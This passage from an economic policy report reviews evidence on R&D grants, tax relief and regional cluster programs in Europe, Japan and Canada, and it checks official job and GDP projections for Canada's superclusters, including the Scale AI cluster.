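The program had rules that should have limited waste. According to What Works Growth, a British centre that reviews evidence on local economic policy, firms had to pay 65 percent of a project's cost and show that they mainly served national or international markets. The market requirement protects local competitors but does less for those in other parts of Britain.

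Some large programs have had no detectable effect. *Cohesion Policy incentives for collaborative industrial research* (Crescenzi, de Blasio and Giua, 2018) studied more than €1 billion of subsidies for joint research projects in Italy between 2007 and 2013. The program did not raise investment, value added or employment at the firms it supported.

### Tax relief

Any firm that does qualifying research can claim tax relief. This spares officials from choosing projects, but it also means the relief pays for a lot of research that firms would have done anyway.

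From 2008, a small or medium-sized British firm could deduct £175 from its taxable profits for every £100 it spent on research wages and materials, while a large firm could deduct £130. A smaller firm without profits could take cash instead. That year the government also doubled the size limits for the higher rate, raising the asset limit from €43 million to €86 million. *Do Tax Incentives Increase Firm Innovation?* (Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues, 2023) compared firms just below the new asset limit with firms just above it, using their assets in 2007, before they had much reason to adjust their accounts.

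A draft of the study, Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2020), sets out the arithmetic. Average R&D spending was £60,400 higher just below the limit than just above it. But the limit on assets was only one of several tests, and being below it raised a firm's chance of getting the better rate by only about 35 percentage points. Dividing by that share, as with the lottery vouchers that some winners never used, gives the effect of the better rate itself:

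£60,400 ÷ 0.353 ≈ £171,000 per firm

Before the reform, the average firm in the sample, including those that did no research, had spent £74,000.

Firms can claim more relief by relabelling ordinary spending as research. The draft cites a Chinese study in which relabelling accounted for about 30 percent of the reported increase in R&D. In Britain, however, patenting also rose by about 60 percent, with no sign of a large fall in quality, and relabelling cannot produce patents. The draft roughly estimates that the whole scheme led to about $2 of private R&D for every $1 of tax revenue the government gave up.

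The effects lasted for up to seven years after the reform, but early gains can disappear. In Creative Credits, a randomised trial of innovation vouchers in Manchester, the winners did better at first and then lost their lead, so an evaluation that stopped early would have overstated the benefit.

Studies of whole countries find much weaker effects than studies of individual firms. Appelt, Bajgar and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *How effective are R&D tax incentives?*, using R&D surveys and tax records from 19 OECD countries between 2000 and 2021. The firm-level records are confidential and cannot leave each country, so the researchers grouped firms by country, industry and size and compared the groups as tax rules changed. On average, $1 of tax relief was associated with about 60 cents of additional R&D.

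Part of the explanation is that country studies assume all eligible firms claim tax relief, when fewer than half of the firms that do R&D get it in the average country and industry. The studies therefore count relief that nobody received and underestimate what each dollar of actual relief achieves. The rest of the explanation is that large firms that spent heavily on R&D get much of the relief but hardly responded to it, while small and medium-sized firms that spent relatively little on R&D responded strongly.

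The two averages can differ widely. In a made-up example, nine small firms get $100,000 each, and each does $200,000 more research. One large firm gets $9.1 million and does no more than before. A study that counts every firm equally would report a success because nine of the ten firms responded strongly, but the government spent $10 million and got $1.8 million of additional research, or 18 cents per dollar.

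### How often public money replaces private money

Suppose a firm would spend €200,000 of its own money on research, and the government gives it a research grant of €100,000.

| What the firm does | Its own spending | Total research |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces its own money with the grant | €100,000 | €200,000 |
| Leaves its own spending unchanged | €200,000 | €300,000 |
| Adds more of its own money | €220,000 | €320,000 |

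The grant in the middle row paid for €100,000 of research that would not otherwise have happened, and only the top row shows crowding-out. Evaluators of grants often report "no effect" for the middle row because they measure the change in the firm's *own* spending.

Reviews often group findings of no significant effect with findings of crowding-out. *Information asymmetry, risk aversion and R&D subsidies* (Ugur and Trushin, 2022) summarises several of these reviews. In one, a meta-analysis by Dimos and Pugh of 660 estimates from 52 studies, about 45 percent of the evidence indicated either no significant effect or crowding-out. An older review that separated the two found additional private spending in 38 studies, no significant effect in 19 and crowding-out in 17. A newer meta-analysis, *The relative effectiveness of R&D tax credits and R&D subsidies* (Dimos, Pugh and colleagues, 2022),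 found significant crowding-out in only 8.4 percent of 347 estimates for subsidies. Depending on the review, subsidies clearly replaced private money in about 8 to 23 percent of results, and failed to attract additional private money much more often.

Such counts are crude because a small study can easily miss a real effect. The newer meta-analysis therefore also estimates the average size of the effect, using 251 estimates for tax credits as well as those for subsidies. Dimos and colleagues conclude that an extra $1 of either kind of support leads firms to spend about 7.5 cents more of their own money on research. Each grant dollar therefore adds about $1.08 to total research spending.

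This average allows for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to publish striking results and leave out dull ones. Dimos and colleagues found signs of it in most of their models for subsidies but not for tax credits. They also found that studies using difference-in-differences report smaller effects of subsidies than other studies. Some of the more positive older results are therefore probably due to selection bias.

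The 60 cents reported by Appelt and colleagues isn't directly comparable with the 7.5 cents, because it counts all additional research, including what the relief paid for. If firms get $1 and do 60 cents more research, their own spending has fallen by 40 cents. The two studies therefore disagree about tax relief more than a quick reading suggests. Appelt and colleagues allow for the weight of large firms in total spending, so their figure is probably the better guide to what a treasury gets for its money.

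### Which firms respond

Ugur and Trushin give the most detailed breakdown by firm size, using records of 43,650 British firms between 1998 and 2012. They weighted the unsubsidised firms so that, as a group, they resembled the subsidised ones in size, age, industry and other characteristics. Overall, subsidies raised the annual growth of privately funded R&D, measured relative to sales, by 4.6 percentage points. The effect was 8.5 points in the smallest quarter of firms and 2.8 points in the next quarter. They found no significant effect in the larger half.

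The dividing line between the smaller and larger halves of firms was about 15 employees. Firms below it received less than 2 percent of the subsidies, while firms with more than 205 employees received about 93 percent. Ugur and Trushin found a similar pattern by age, with significant effects in the younger half of firms and none in the older half, which received 85 percent of the subsidies.

The comparison group in this study is a weak point. Only about 7 percent of the yearly observations are of unsubsidised firms, and those firms are unusual. On average, they spent about £6 million a year of their own money on R&D, eleven times as much as the subsidised firms. The weighting therefore relies heavily on the unsubsidised firms that look typical.

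The best-supported explanation for the pattern is that small and young firms have good projects they cannot finance. In the British tax study, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found significant effects only in industries where firms hold little cash relative to their capital. Appelt and colleagues found that small firms responded more strongly than large ones in spending on wages and materials, but that the two responded alike in spending on machinery and buildings, which can serve as collateral. Howell concluded that a rival explanation, that a grant attracts investors by acting as a seal of approval, probably does not account for the American results.

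Dimos and colleagues found that tax credits were slightly less effective for small firms than for large ones in two of their four models, and their evidence on subsidies leans weakly the same way. They suggest that an earlier meta-analysis found the opposite because it did not control for other differences between studies. But they had only 12 studies of tax credits and searched for them in 2018, long before Appelt and colleagues published their 19-country results. Direct comparisons of small and large firms within the same program seem more informative, and those in Italy and Britain favour small firms.

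"Small" also means different things in these studies. The effect in Ugur and Trushin's data fades out above 15 employees. Howell's firms had 35 employees on average, and the British tax study covers firms with assets of around €86 million. A finding about one group may not hold for another.

Giving all the money to the smallest firms would do little to increase a country's total R&D. In Ugur and Trushin's data, firms with up to 15 employees did 1.3 percent of privately funded R&D. If they each did 10 percent more, the national total would rise by about 0.1 percent. A government that wants a large increase in research spending needs large firms to respond, but the evidence is weakest for those firms.

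### Gains to other firms

A grant can fail by every measure discussed so far and still be worth its cost. Suppose a firm gets €1 million to develop a sensor, cannot make it work and lays off the team. Two of the engineers join a competitor and use what they learned from the failure to build a version that earns €3 million more than it cost. An evaluation that covered only funded firms would show no benefit from the grant.

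The British tax study is one of the few to measure such spillovers. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues paired each firm near the asset limit with other firms that patented mainly in the same field. Which side of the limit a firm was on was largely a matter of chance, so if a firm just below it did more research and its partner then filed more patents, the partner's extra patents were probably a spillover. Across all fields, the effect on partners' patents was small and not statistically significant. In fields with up to about 200 firms, it was about 40 percent as large as the effect on the firm's own patents.

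That figure is for a single partner, so a firm with three partners would generate more patents at those partners combined than at home. This would be a very good result if true, but it is a little hard to believe. One firm's work should be easier to trace in a small field, as the draft argues, but the researchers chose the 200-firm boundary after seeing where the effect appeared. The study provides stronger evidence that research spillovers exist than of how large they are.

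In broader estimates, too, R&D returns more to society than to the firm that pays for it. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues cite typical returns of 7 to 15 percent for the firm and 30 to 50 percent for society as a whole. Appelt and colleagues cite another estimate of 21 percent for the firm and 55 percent for society. On these figures, society gains two to seven times as much as the firm.

With spillovers of that size, a subsidy can benefit the country even if some of it doesn't fund additional research. Suppose $1 of tax relief leads to 60 cents of additional research, and each dollar of research is worth $2 to the country. The research is then worth $1.20 and uses 60 cents of labor and materials, a gain of 60 cents. The other 40 cents moves from taxpayers to shareholders, which may be unfair but does not make the country poorer. Taxes also discourage some work and investment, and if raising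 the dollar costs the economy 25 cents in this way, the net gain falls to 35 cents. If a dollar of research is worth only $1.30, the gain before that cost is 18 cents, and the country loses 7 cents overall.

The value of research to other people therefore matters as much as the amount of additional research. That value is also much harder to measure for a particular program, because the beneficiaries may be anywhere. Some will be abroad, and a government that counts only gains to its own citizens should exclude their gains.

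### What carries over to AI grants

The best explanation for the success of small grants is that the firms receiving them were short of money, so the value of such grants for AI depends on which AI firms are short of money. Howell's study covered energy start-ups from 1995 to 2013, and investors found their technology very hard to assess. If several investors are competing for shares in a promising AI start-up, a grant is more likely to replace money the company could have raised elsewhere. A small company building specialised software in a city with few investors has more in common with Howell's firms.

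The technology companies that spend most on AI closely resemble the large, research-intensive firms in the study by Appelt and colleagues. Their AI budgets are so big that most public grants would hardly affect their plans. On the existing evidence, a government should assume that a subsidy to such a company mostly pays for work the company would have done anyway, unless specific evidence shows otherwise.

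Computing costs complicate the comparison because a firm can use chips it owns as collateral for a bank loan, but computing power rented from a cloud provider is as hard to borrow against as wages. Grants for rented computing could therefore work much like the research grants in the older studies, at least for small firms.

But $150,000 may not cover much of the cost of training a large model. The average award from Canada's AI Compute Access Fund, C$1.5 million, is roughly the size of the energy department's second award, which had disappointing results. The Canadian awards won't necessarily have the same results, since a computing project may need more money to test an idea. A fund could find out whether it does by first offering some applicants a small amount of computing time and comparing their progress with that of firms that narrowly missed out.

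Some of the money may also go toward higher prices. Howell found that the first award raised average wages at winning firms by about 11 percent. The firms may have hired better-qualified staff, or they may have used part of the grant to pay more for the same work. The second is more likely where AI engineers are scarce.

The older studies rely heavily on patents, which suit AI less well. In the British tax study, patents rose proportionally more in information and communication technology than overall, so the method can still work for software. But many AI developers publish their results or keep them secret instead of patenting them, and an evaluator who counted only patents would miss that work. A seven-year follow-up is useful for judging a tax scheme, but an AI product may be obsolete long before then.

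There is the least evidence on subsidies that help firms *use* AI, such as the crane-scheduling project in Canada. The programs in this section paid mainly for research or for investment in general, so the business case for an adoption subsidy should not include the large social returns to research without separate evidence.

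## Do programs that build regional technology clusters work?

Gains to other firms are the main purpose of a cluster program, rather than a side effect as they are with a research grant. Firms in clusters do tend to be more productive, though usually by only a few percent. The case for a cluster program also requires that governments can create clusters or improve existing ones, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

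### Why firms gain from being close together

A cluster is a group of connected firms and institutions that work in the same field and region, such as the software companies of Silicon Valley. *Public support to clusters* (Martin, Mayer and Mayneris, 2010) summarises the three reasons that the British economist Alfred Marshall gave in the late nineteenth century for why such firms might do well.

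Technology firms can benefit from being near each other in three ways. First, they can share suppliers. A lone robotics firm may have to order custom parts from far away, but fifty such firms can keep a specialist workshop in business nearby. Second, they can draw on a deep labour market. Engineers are more willing to learn a narrow skill if several local employers would pay for it, and firms are more likely to find people who fit their vacancies. Third, ideas spread as people pick up methods from their neighbours and take them along when they change jobs.

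All three involve spillovers, so the market may provide too little of them. The workshop cannot charge its customers for everything they gain from having it nearby, and firms may train too few people if they expect rivals to hire them away. Duranton (2011), in *California Dreamin’*, accepts this argument but finds that the gains from clustering are small. Economists usually express them as an elasticity, e:

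productivity after ÷ productivity before = (cluster size after ÷ cluster size before)ᵉ

In the studies that Duranton reviews, e is mostly between 0.02 and 0.10. Part of that effect comes from differences in who works in clusters. Britain's most productive financiers tend to work in London, so they would probably earn more than those in Leeds even if the cluster did nothing for them. When Duranton and two colleagues accounted for such differences with data that followed individual French workers, e fell from 0.043 to 0.021. At the lower figure, doubling the size of a local industry raises its wages by 1.5 percent instead of 3 percent.

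Technology workers may gain more from clustering than other workers. According to the C.D. Howe Institute, a Canadian policy institute, doubling the geographic concentration of an average manufacturing industry raises blue-collar wages by about 1 percent, but white-collar wages in high-tech industries rise by about 5 percent. Ideas seem to travel more easily than early research suggested. That research found that patents were nearly three times as likely to be cited from within their own metropolitan area as from elsewhere, but Duranton reports that later work put the local advantage at no more than 25 percent. Duranton also cites evidence that specialised places produce fewer innovations than places with a mix of industries.

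### What a government would have to get right

Even a real productivity gain may not make people in the cluster better off. If a program makes firms in a cluster more productive, they can pay higher wages. Workers and other firms then move in, and land becomes scarcer. If everyone can move freely, this continues until higher rents and longer commutes cancel the gain, and landowners end up with the benefit. In practice people are less mobile, so residents would keep some of the gain.

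In Duranton's model, existing clusters may also be too crowded. Everyone might gain if some firms left to start a new one, but no firm wants to be the first to move to an empty business park. A government could in theory coordinate the move, but that would shrink successful clusters, which most advocates of cluster policy want to make larger. There may also be little to correct, since Martin and colleagues found in earlier work that French clusters were already close to the size that maximised productivity gains.

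Politics makes success less likely. Firms know more about their prospects than officials do, and officials know more than voters. Voters can judge rubbish collection far more easily than they can judge whether a biotechnology cluster is working. Declining firms have a strong incentive to lobby for a program, and politicians like projects that sound exciting. Duranton therefore advises local governments to concentrate on transport, planning and public services. The institution that paid for Duranton's study asked to remain anonymous because it strongly disagreed with the conclusions.

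Suppose a program enlarges a local industry by 20 percent, starting from 10,000 workers who each produce €80,000 a year. With e between 0.021 and 0.043, the original workers become 0.4 to 0.8 percent more productive, which adds roughly €3 million to €6 million a year. That could justify a program costing €1 million a year but not one costing €20 million. This estimate leaves out the output of the new workers, most of whom would otherwise have worked elsewhere.

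This calculation covers only the benefits of a cluster's size. A program could also make a cluster work better without enlarging it, for example by introducing firms to researchers. Most of the programs that economists have evaluated attempted this kind of improvement.

### Two French programs

France began supporting "local productive systems" in 1999. These were groups of firms in the same industry and area that planned joint projects, such as developing a common brand or promoting exports. The average subsidy was only about €37,500 and went to the organisation running the project, often a local public body. Martin and colleagues followed 483 manufacturing firms from 39 of these groups between 1996 and 2004 and compared them with other French manufacturers.

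A difference-in-differences estimate suggested that joining lowered a firm's productivity by about 2 percent. But the firms that joined had already been falling behind, so the parallel-trends assumption did not hold. When the researchers compared changes in growth rates instead, they found a gain of about 2 percent that was barely statistically significant. Another method, which accounted for each firm's recent productivity trend, found no effect. Their graphs show that the decline paused after firms joined and then resumed, so any benefit was probably weak and brief. They found no effect on employment or exports.

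These results may make the program look slightly better than it was, because most managers listed only members that were still in business in 2006, which leaves out those that had failed. Firms in groups with larger subsidies did no better once the researchers had allowed for permanent differences between firms, which is evidence against the objection that €37,500 was too little to change anything.

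The next French program was far larger. From 2005, the government supported what became 71 "competitiveness clusters", with €1.5 billion for each three-year phase. Much of the money paid for joint research by companies and public laboratories. *France's Business Clusters Found to Pay Off* (2017), by the French government's policy-analysis body, France Stratégie, reports that each euro of public funding led to three euros of research spending, almost two of which came from the companies. This is much more than the average of $1.08 per grant dollar in Dimos and colleagues' meta-analysis, so the result may partly reflect which firms joined.

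Cluster membership led firms to do more research, but by 2012 it had made no detectable difference to their sales, patents, exports, total staff or value added. An update, France Stratégie's *Competitiveness clusters* (2020), again found an increase in research spending at small and medium-sized firms but none at larger ones. Cooperation was a central aim of the policy, and the update found that relationships within clusters had become more varied but the number of collaborations was falling. It found no solid evidence of benefits to neighbouring areas.

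### Bavaria and the German biotechnology contests

The most encouraging early result comes from Bavaria, where the state government introduced a policy in 1999 to promote cooperation in selected industries. Falck, Heblich and Kipar (2010), in *Industrial innovation*, used a triple difference. They asked whether innovation rose more in the target industries than in other industries, and whether that gap widened more in Bavaria than in the rest of Germany. With made-up figures for the share of firms that innovate, the calculation looks like this:

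| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bavaria, target industries | 40% | 50% | +10 |
| Bavaria, other industries | 30% | 34% | +4 |
| Elsewhere, target industries | 40% | 43% | +3 |
| Elsewhere, other industries | 30% | 32% | +2 |

effect = (10 − 4) − (3 − 2) = 5 percentage points

This controls for both a Bavaria-wide boom and a Germany-wide boom in the target industries. But a boom limited to Bavaria's target industries would still look like an effect of the policy.

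Falck and colleagues estimated that the policy made firms in target industries 4.6 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to innovate, while R&D spending fell by 19.4 percent on average. Firms also gained better access to outside knowledge, public research institutes and suitable staff, so they may have been able to innovate with less research of their own. In an evaluation of research grants, the same drop in spending would look like failure. However, a firm can count as an innovator after a minor improvement, so the result does not show that the innovations were worth more than the research that firms gave up. A 2008 version of the study, *The Extension of Clusters*, attributes the gain mainly to large firms, whereas the French program affected mainly small ones.

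In the 1990s, the German federal government ran a contest called BioRegio, in which 17 regions submitted plans for developing biotechnology and four won. A later contest, BioProfile, used the same approach. *Does Cluster Policy Trigger R&D Activity?* (Engel, Mitze and colleagues, 2013) evaluated both. An earlier version, *Does the support of innovative clusters sustainably foster R&D activity?*, describes the design, which compares winning regions with losing regions and with regions that never entered.

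Winning regions generally did better in R&D than the others. The losing regions had also brought their firms and scientists together to write a plan, but Engel and colleagues found no benefit from this. Their estimates for winning regions after funding ended were mixed. Engel and Heneric (2005), in *Stimuliert der BioRegio-Wettbewerb die Bildung von Biotechnologieclustern*, found that the biotechnology industry did not become significantly more concentrated in winning regions than in losing ones. The contests seem to have increased research, but there is little sign that they built clusters that would keep growing without support.

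### Universities and networks in Japan

Japan's economy ministry designated 19 industrial clusters in 2001. Its model was Silicon Valley, according to Okubo and Okazaki (2015) in *Industrial Policy for Industrial Clustering*. The economists Junichi Nishimura and Hiroyuki Okamuro evaluated the project with data on 229 small firms. *Promoting universities’ patenting and firms’ publication* reports that joining a cluster had no effect on a firm's research productivity, measured by patents, but that firms working with the cluster's core universities did improve. Research with local partners in general was associated with fewer and lower-quality patents, which counts against the theory that closeness helps.

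Japan's science ministry ran separate programs from 2002 to 2009 in which only academics could lead projects and receive its subsidies. *Promoting universities’ patenting and firms’ publication* compares the same universities and firms before and after they joined. After joining, both spent more on research, universities applied for more patents, and firms published more scientific papers, so each side seems to have moved a little towards the other's way of working.

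In *University-Industry R&D Collaboration as an Engine of Firm Growth?*, Ikeuchi and Okamuro (2019) found that the science ministry's programs increased joint research, but the performance of participating firms did not improve significantly. Labour productivity at factories in the cluster areas fell relative to factories elsewhere.

### Newer evidence from London and Flanders

In 2010 the British government launched Tech City, a program of marketing, business support and networking for technology firms around Old Street in east London. About 2,800 firms were already there. *Does Light Touch Cluster Policy Work?* (Nathan, 2019) used difference-in-differences and synthetic control to compare neighbourhoods within a kilometre of the Old Street roundabout with the rest of London from 1997 to 2017.

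The main estimates look good. Hardware and software workplaces increased by 27 percent, and employment in them rose by 44 percent, or 1,167 extra jobs. In advertising, media and other digital content, the number of workplaces rose by 7.9 percent. Revenue per worker rose by 13.9 percent in digital content but may have fallen slightly in hardware and software, perhaps because new firms faced more competition and higher rents.

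Nathan then tested the method on the years before the program existed and found an "effect" there, with larger yearly changes in 2008–10 than in 2011–17. The media had discovered "Silicon Roundabout" in 2008, so the government may have joined a boom already under way. The firms that moved in came mainly from other parts of London, so most of the jobs they brought were not new to the city.

The most favourable recent evaluation is of the "spearhead clusters" in Flanders, Belgium, which began in 2017 and cover fields such as chemistry, logistics and energy. Like Canada's superclusters, they aim to promote innovation, and the government deliberately chose strong industries. In *Cluster Policy, Innovation, and Firm Productivity*, Angelino, Czarnitzki and Volckaert (2024) used difference-in-differences on 10,965 firms, 623 of them members for at least two years. They found that joining raised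 productivity by 1 to 4.4 percent, depending on the method. In a revised version (2025), they put the gain at about 4 percent and found that it was smaller where members were further apart, which is consistent with knowledge spreading more easily over short distances.

The true gain may be smaller. Before joining, the median member had a turnover of €36 million. Producing 4 percent more from the same labour, capital and materials would be worth about €1.4 million a year to that firm, yet membership usually costs less than €1,000. Members can also apply for research subsidies, so if joining were this profitable, more firms would probably have joined. Angelino and colleagues note earlier research suggesting that the most productive firms are more likely to join, and some may have joined just as their productivity was starting to grow faster than that of other firms. The result on distance makes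 a real effect more plausible but does not establish its size.

### Why clusters are harder to evaluate than grants

A grant agency may have thousands of applicants, but a government usually names only a handful of clusters. Suppose it supports one of ten similar cities, and that city then grows faster than the other nine. Chance alone would produce this result one time in ten. Data on thousands of firms help less than one might think, because firms in the same cluster share the same good and bad luck. A standard formula for the number of independent firms that a sample is worth is

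effective sample = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of firms, m is the number per cluster, and ρ is the correlation between outcomes of firms in the same cluster. The Flemish study has 623 members in six clusters, or about 104 per cluster. If ρ were only 0.05, the members would provide about as much information as 100 unrelated firms.

Governments also choose sites for reasons related to how those sites will perform. The French local productive systems were mostly in struggling industries and regions, although the official aim was to promote competitiveness, and the simplest estimate of their effect was negative. Flanders chose its strongest industries, and the estimate was positive. These choices may explain part of the difference. Losing applicants in a contest such as BioRegio are a better comparison group, but there are few of them, and the judges presumably had reasons for preferring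 the winners.

The hardest problem is that a successful cluster program is supposed to benefit firms it doesn't fund. Comparing members with their neighbours therefore hides part of the benefit, while firms far away differ from members in more ways. But *Promoting universities’ patenting and firms’ publication* cites a study of a more recent German cluster competition that found harm to local firms in industries outside the program. The comparison group in Bavaria included such firms, so if the policy harmed them, for example by drawing away their engineers, the estimated benefit was too high.

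Many of the direct results of these programs are also intangible, which makes them hard to connect to the later performance of a firm or region (Wilson, 2022). A conversation at a cluster event may lead to a product five years later, and neither company may remember how the project began.

### Would more time or better coordination change the verdict?

Supporters of cluster policy argue that evaluations end too early. Silicon Valley took decades to develop, while the Flemish data end about three years after the first clusters opened. Even ordinary innovation grants take time to produce results, according to the University of Oulu's *Public funding helps companies create innovations*, which describes a Finnish study published in 2026. The objection is reasonable for Flanders but less convincing for the French competitiveness clusters, which showed no gain in sales or value added after seven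 years, and for the German contests, which had mixed results after funding ended.

Supporters should also be able to name a result that would improve before productivity does. If a cluster works by connecting people, the number of joint projects should rise first. In France that number fell, although France Stratégie notes that firms may have had fewer but better collaborations, or more partners in other clusters.

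The other reply is that evaluators pay too much attention to subsidies, when the main benefit comes from introducing people who would not otherwise have met. Nishimura and Okamuro's *Subsidy and networking* gives this some support, finding that networking support was more effective than direct subsidies in Japan's industrial clusters. The Bavarian policy also promoted cooperation, but so did France's local productive systems, which achieved little. Introductions also do not always create the intended network. Cantner, Graf and Hinzmann (2013) found that small firms in a German cluster competition used it to connect with leading local organisations but made fewer links with each other.

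Coordination is cheap, so a gain too small to justify a large research budget might easily cover the cost of a few staff who know the local firms and laboratories. Even Duranton sees a place for local governments as go-betweens for companies and universities. Nathan, writing for LSE, argues that this kind of light support may work in established clusters but is less likely to create one from scratch. It is therefore least likely to work in cities with few technology firms, which have the most to gain from a new cluster.

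## What happened when Canada's AI cluster was measured against its promises?

In its 2017 budget, the Canadian government set aside C$918 million over five years for five "superclusters", in which companies, universities and other bodies would do research together. It expected industry and other partners to add C$1,087 million, and projected 50,000 new jobs and C$50 billion of additional GDP over ten years. The official assessments have not compared participants with similar firms outside the program, so they cannot show how many jobs the clusters created, but they suggest that the projections were far too high.

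One of the five clusters, Scale AI in Montréal, focuses on artificial intelligence. It was to get C$230 million in federal money, according to ISED's *Audit of the Innovation Supercluster Initiative* (2023). In an earlier evaluation, ISED (2022) describes the cluster's purpose as building supply chains in which software predicts where and when products are needed. The other four clusters cover digital technology, plant proteins, manufacturing and oceans. Each cluster is a non-profit company whose industry-led board chooses the projects. Most of the published results combine all five, so there is little evidence about the AI cluster alone.

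### The Budget Officer's check

The Parliamentary Budget Officer, who provides financial analysis to Canada's Parliament, examined the projections in *The Innovation Superclusters Initiative* (2020). The test of the GDP figure was a single division:

implied multiplier = C$50 billion ÷ (C$0.918 billion + C$1.087 billion) ≈ 25

Every dollar the government and its partners spent would have to raise GDP by C$25. In the studies the Budget Officer reviewed, a dollar of research spending raised GDP by C$3 to C$8. The highest multiplier, 8.82, was for American military research and covered effects over several decades. Even that would raise GDP by only about C$18 billion. Many of the studies were of medical research, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much.

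The calculation also favors the program by counting all of the partners' money as new spending. If companies would have spent half of their C$1,087 million on research anyway, the program added about C$1.46 billion of spending, and the highest multiplier gives C$13 billion.

The Budget Officer estimated job creation from the funded projects' reports. Of the 45 projects announced by March 2020, 24 had reported job figures. Together they expected to create 2,594 jobs with C$183 million, or about 14 jobs per million dollars. The Budget Officer applied that rate to all planned project spending and estimated 27,341 direct jobs, a little over half the number promised.

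This estimate is less reliable than its precision suggests. The 2,594 jobs were what the projects expected to create, and nobody knew whether the jobs would be full-time or permanent. The other 21 projects reported no job figures, and the estimate assumes they would create jobs at the same rate. If they created none, the same method gives about 18,000 jobs for the whole program. However, the estimate leaves out jobs at suppliers, which the government may have included in its 50,000.

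Scale AI's projects accounted for an estimated 970 jobs and C$83 million of spending, or about C$86,000 per expected job, compared with C$71,000 across the five clusters. They also accounted for 2,757 of the 3,109 workers that the clusters' projects planned to train.

The Budget Officer could not test whether the program met its main goal of accelerating innovation. ISED said it would monitor things like productivity and new products, but it supplied no numerical targets to measure them against.

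The clusters' chief executives immediately objected that the report's data stopped on 6 March 2020, seven months before publication (Lowey, 2020, *Parliamentary Budget Officer's pessimistic report on innovation superclusters used outdated data*). By that date the program had spent C$30 million instead of the planned C$104 million. Julien Billot, who ran Scale AI, said it had committed another C$30 million to nine projects by the end of March. He added that payments always lag behind commitments because the clusters repay companies only after the companies have spent their own money.

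That is a fair answer to the criticism about slow spending, but it doesn't address the other two findings, because the Budget Officer assumed that the clusters and their partners would eventually spend every dollar. The executives also thought it was too early to forecast results. But the government had forecast 50,000 jobs with even less evidence, before there were any projects.

ISED's *Global Innovation Clusters by the numbers* gives more recent totals of C$1.28 billion in federal funding and C$2.11 billion in partner contributions, as of December 2025. The multiplier would have to be about 15 for this C$3.39 billion to produce C$50 billion of GDP, which is still well above the highest estimate in the Budget Officer's review. The government promised C$50 billion for a smaller budget, so the extra money should have produced extra benefits.

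### How spending becomes a benefit

ISED hired the consulting firm Ernst & Young (EY) to analyse the program and published the much more detailed figures that resulted in *Global Innovation Clusters* (2024). EY estimated that the clusters had contributed C$3.3 billion to GDP and 34,958 full-time jobs by March 2024, and that the GDP contribution would reach C$13 billion to C$16 billion by 2034–35.

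EY used an *input–output model*, which uses a table of links between industries to estimate the total economic activity that an amount of spending generates. Suppose a company spends C$100,000 on a software project. Of this, C$60,000 goes to wages and profits, which count as the direct contribution to GDP. The other C$40,000 goes to suppliers, who spend C$15,000 on imports and make an indirect contribution of C$25,000 in wages and profits within Canada. Employees of all these firms then spend their wages in shops and restaurants, which adds an "induced" contribution of, say, C$20,000, for a total of C$105,000.

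In a full model, the same steps take the form

x = f + Ax, so x = (I − A)⁻¹f

Here f lists the project's purchases from each industry, and x is the total output each industry must produce to supply them. The table A shows how much each industry buys from every other industry per dollar of its own output, and I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. Multiplying each industry's output by the share that becomes wages and profits gives the contribution to GDP. To include induced effects, the modeller treats households as another industry that sells labour and buys consumer goods. Statistics Canada, the national statistical agency, publishes the links among 236 industries.

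Nothing in this calculation depends on whether the software works. If the engineers deleted it on the last day of the project, its C$100,000 of spending would still contribute C$105,000 to GDP. EY did add two later effects, revenue from products that reach the market and "follow-on" investment that projects attract after they start. Adding up its yearly figures shows how much each source contributes:

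| Source of GDP, in billions of Canadian dollars | To March 2024 | To March 2035, most likely case |
|---|---|---|
| Federal spending | 1.23 | 2.27 |
| Partners' spending | 1.63 | 3.67 |
| Follow-on investment | 0 | 4.90 |
| Revenue from new products | 0.42 | 2.99 |
| Total | 3.28 | 13.83 |

About C$2.9 billion of the C$3.3 billion so far is the effect of the program's own spending. That spending is an input, although its modelled effect looks like an outcome. Revenue from new products, which is much closer to the clusters' purpose, accounts for 13 percent. Even in the forecast for 2035, more than three-quarters of the total comes from money that governments, partners and investors put in.

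The job figures have the same problem, since 32,737 of the 34,958 jobs come from spending by the government and its partners. They are also sums of yearly figures, so a person who worked on a project for four years counts as four jobs. EY's tables show 8,244 jobs for the year to March 2024 alone. For 2034–35, they show 10,056 in the most likely case and 13,887 in the most optimistic. If the government's figure of 50,000 jobs meant lasting positions, it should be compared with these yearly figures, which already include jobs at suppliers and in shops.

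The GDP forecast also falls short. The cumulative C$8.1 billion that EY expected by March 2029, more than ten years after the program began, is about a sixth of the promised C$50 billion. EY's method counts almost every dollar spent as a gain, which should have made the promise easy to keep.

EY discloses most of the model's weaknesses. The model assumes that prices stay fixed and that firms can always hire more people without taking them from other employers. It also leaves out what else the money could have done. If the government had cut taxes by C$1 billion instead, households would have spent much of that money, and the same model would have shown a large contribution to GDP from the tax cut. The program's net effect is the difference between the two contributions, which the model does not calculate. EY therefore warns that its results "should not be interpreted as causal impacts", although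 it introduces the study as an analysis of outcomes "attributable to program funding and activities". EY also relied on data it had not audited.

The model can also understate benefits, especially for AI, because it assumes fixed links between industries and has no good way to represent a technology that changes how firms work. If a hospital buys scheduling software from a Scale AI project and treats more patients with the same staff, the model includes the software company's revenue but not the extra treatment. Scale AI's true value could therefore be higher or lower than EY's estimate, and a more careful input–output model would not show which.

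### Do fast-growing firms show that the clusters work?

ISED also publishes a comparison with a national baseline, which looks more like a test. Of the small and medium-sized firms that were project partners in 2024–25, 42.8 percent were high-growth by revenue, against a baseline of 6.8 percent. Above these figures, the department writes that firms are "scaling up" with the clusters' support.

The gap of 36 percentage points is the program's effect plus selection bias, and the bias is probably large. Firms join a cluster project because they have a new technology to develop and enough money to pay their share of the cost. Few corner shops or family restaurants do, but a national baseline presumably includes many of them.

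Mismatched dates weaken the comparison further. The list of partners is from 2024–25, the data on their growth are from 2022, and the national baseline is from 2021, when the pandemic still disrupted many businesses. A firm that grew quickly in 2022 and joined its first project in 2024 counts as a high-growth partner, even though it grew before it joined. ISED notes that "one can't definitively say" that taking part produced these results. That caveat is too mild, because taking part could not have produced the 2022 growth of the firms that joined later.

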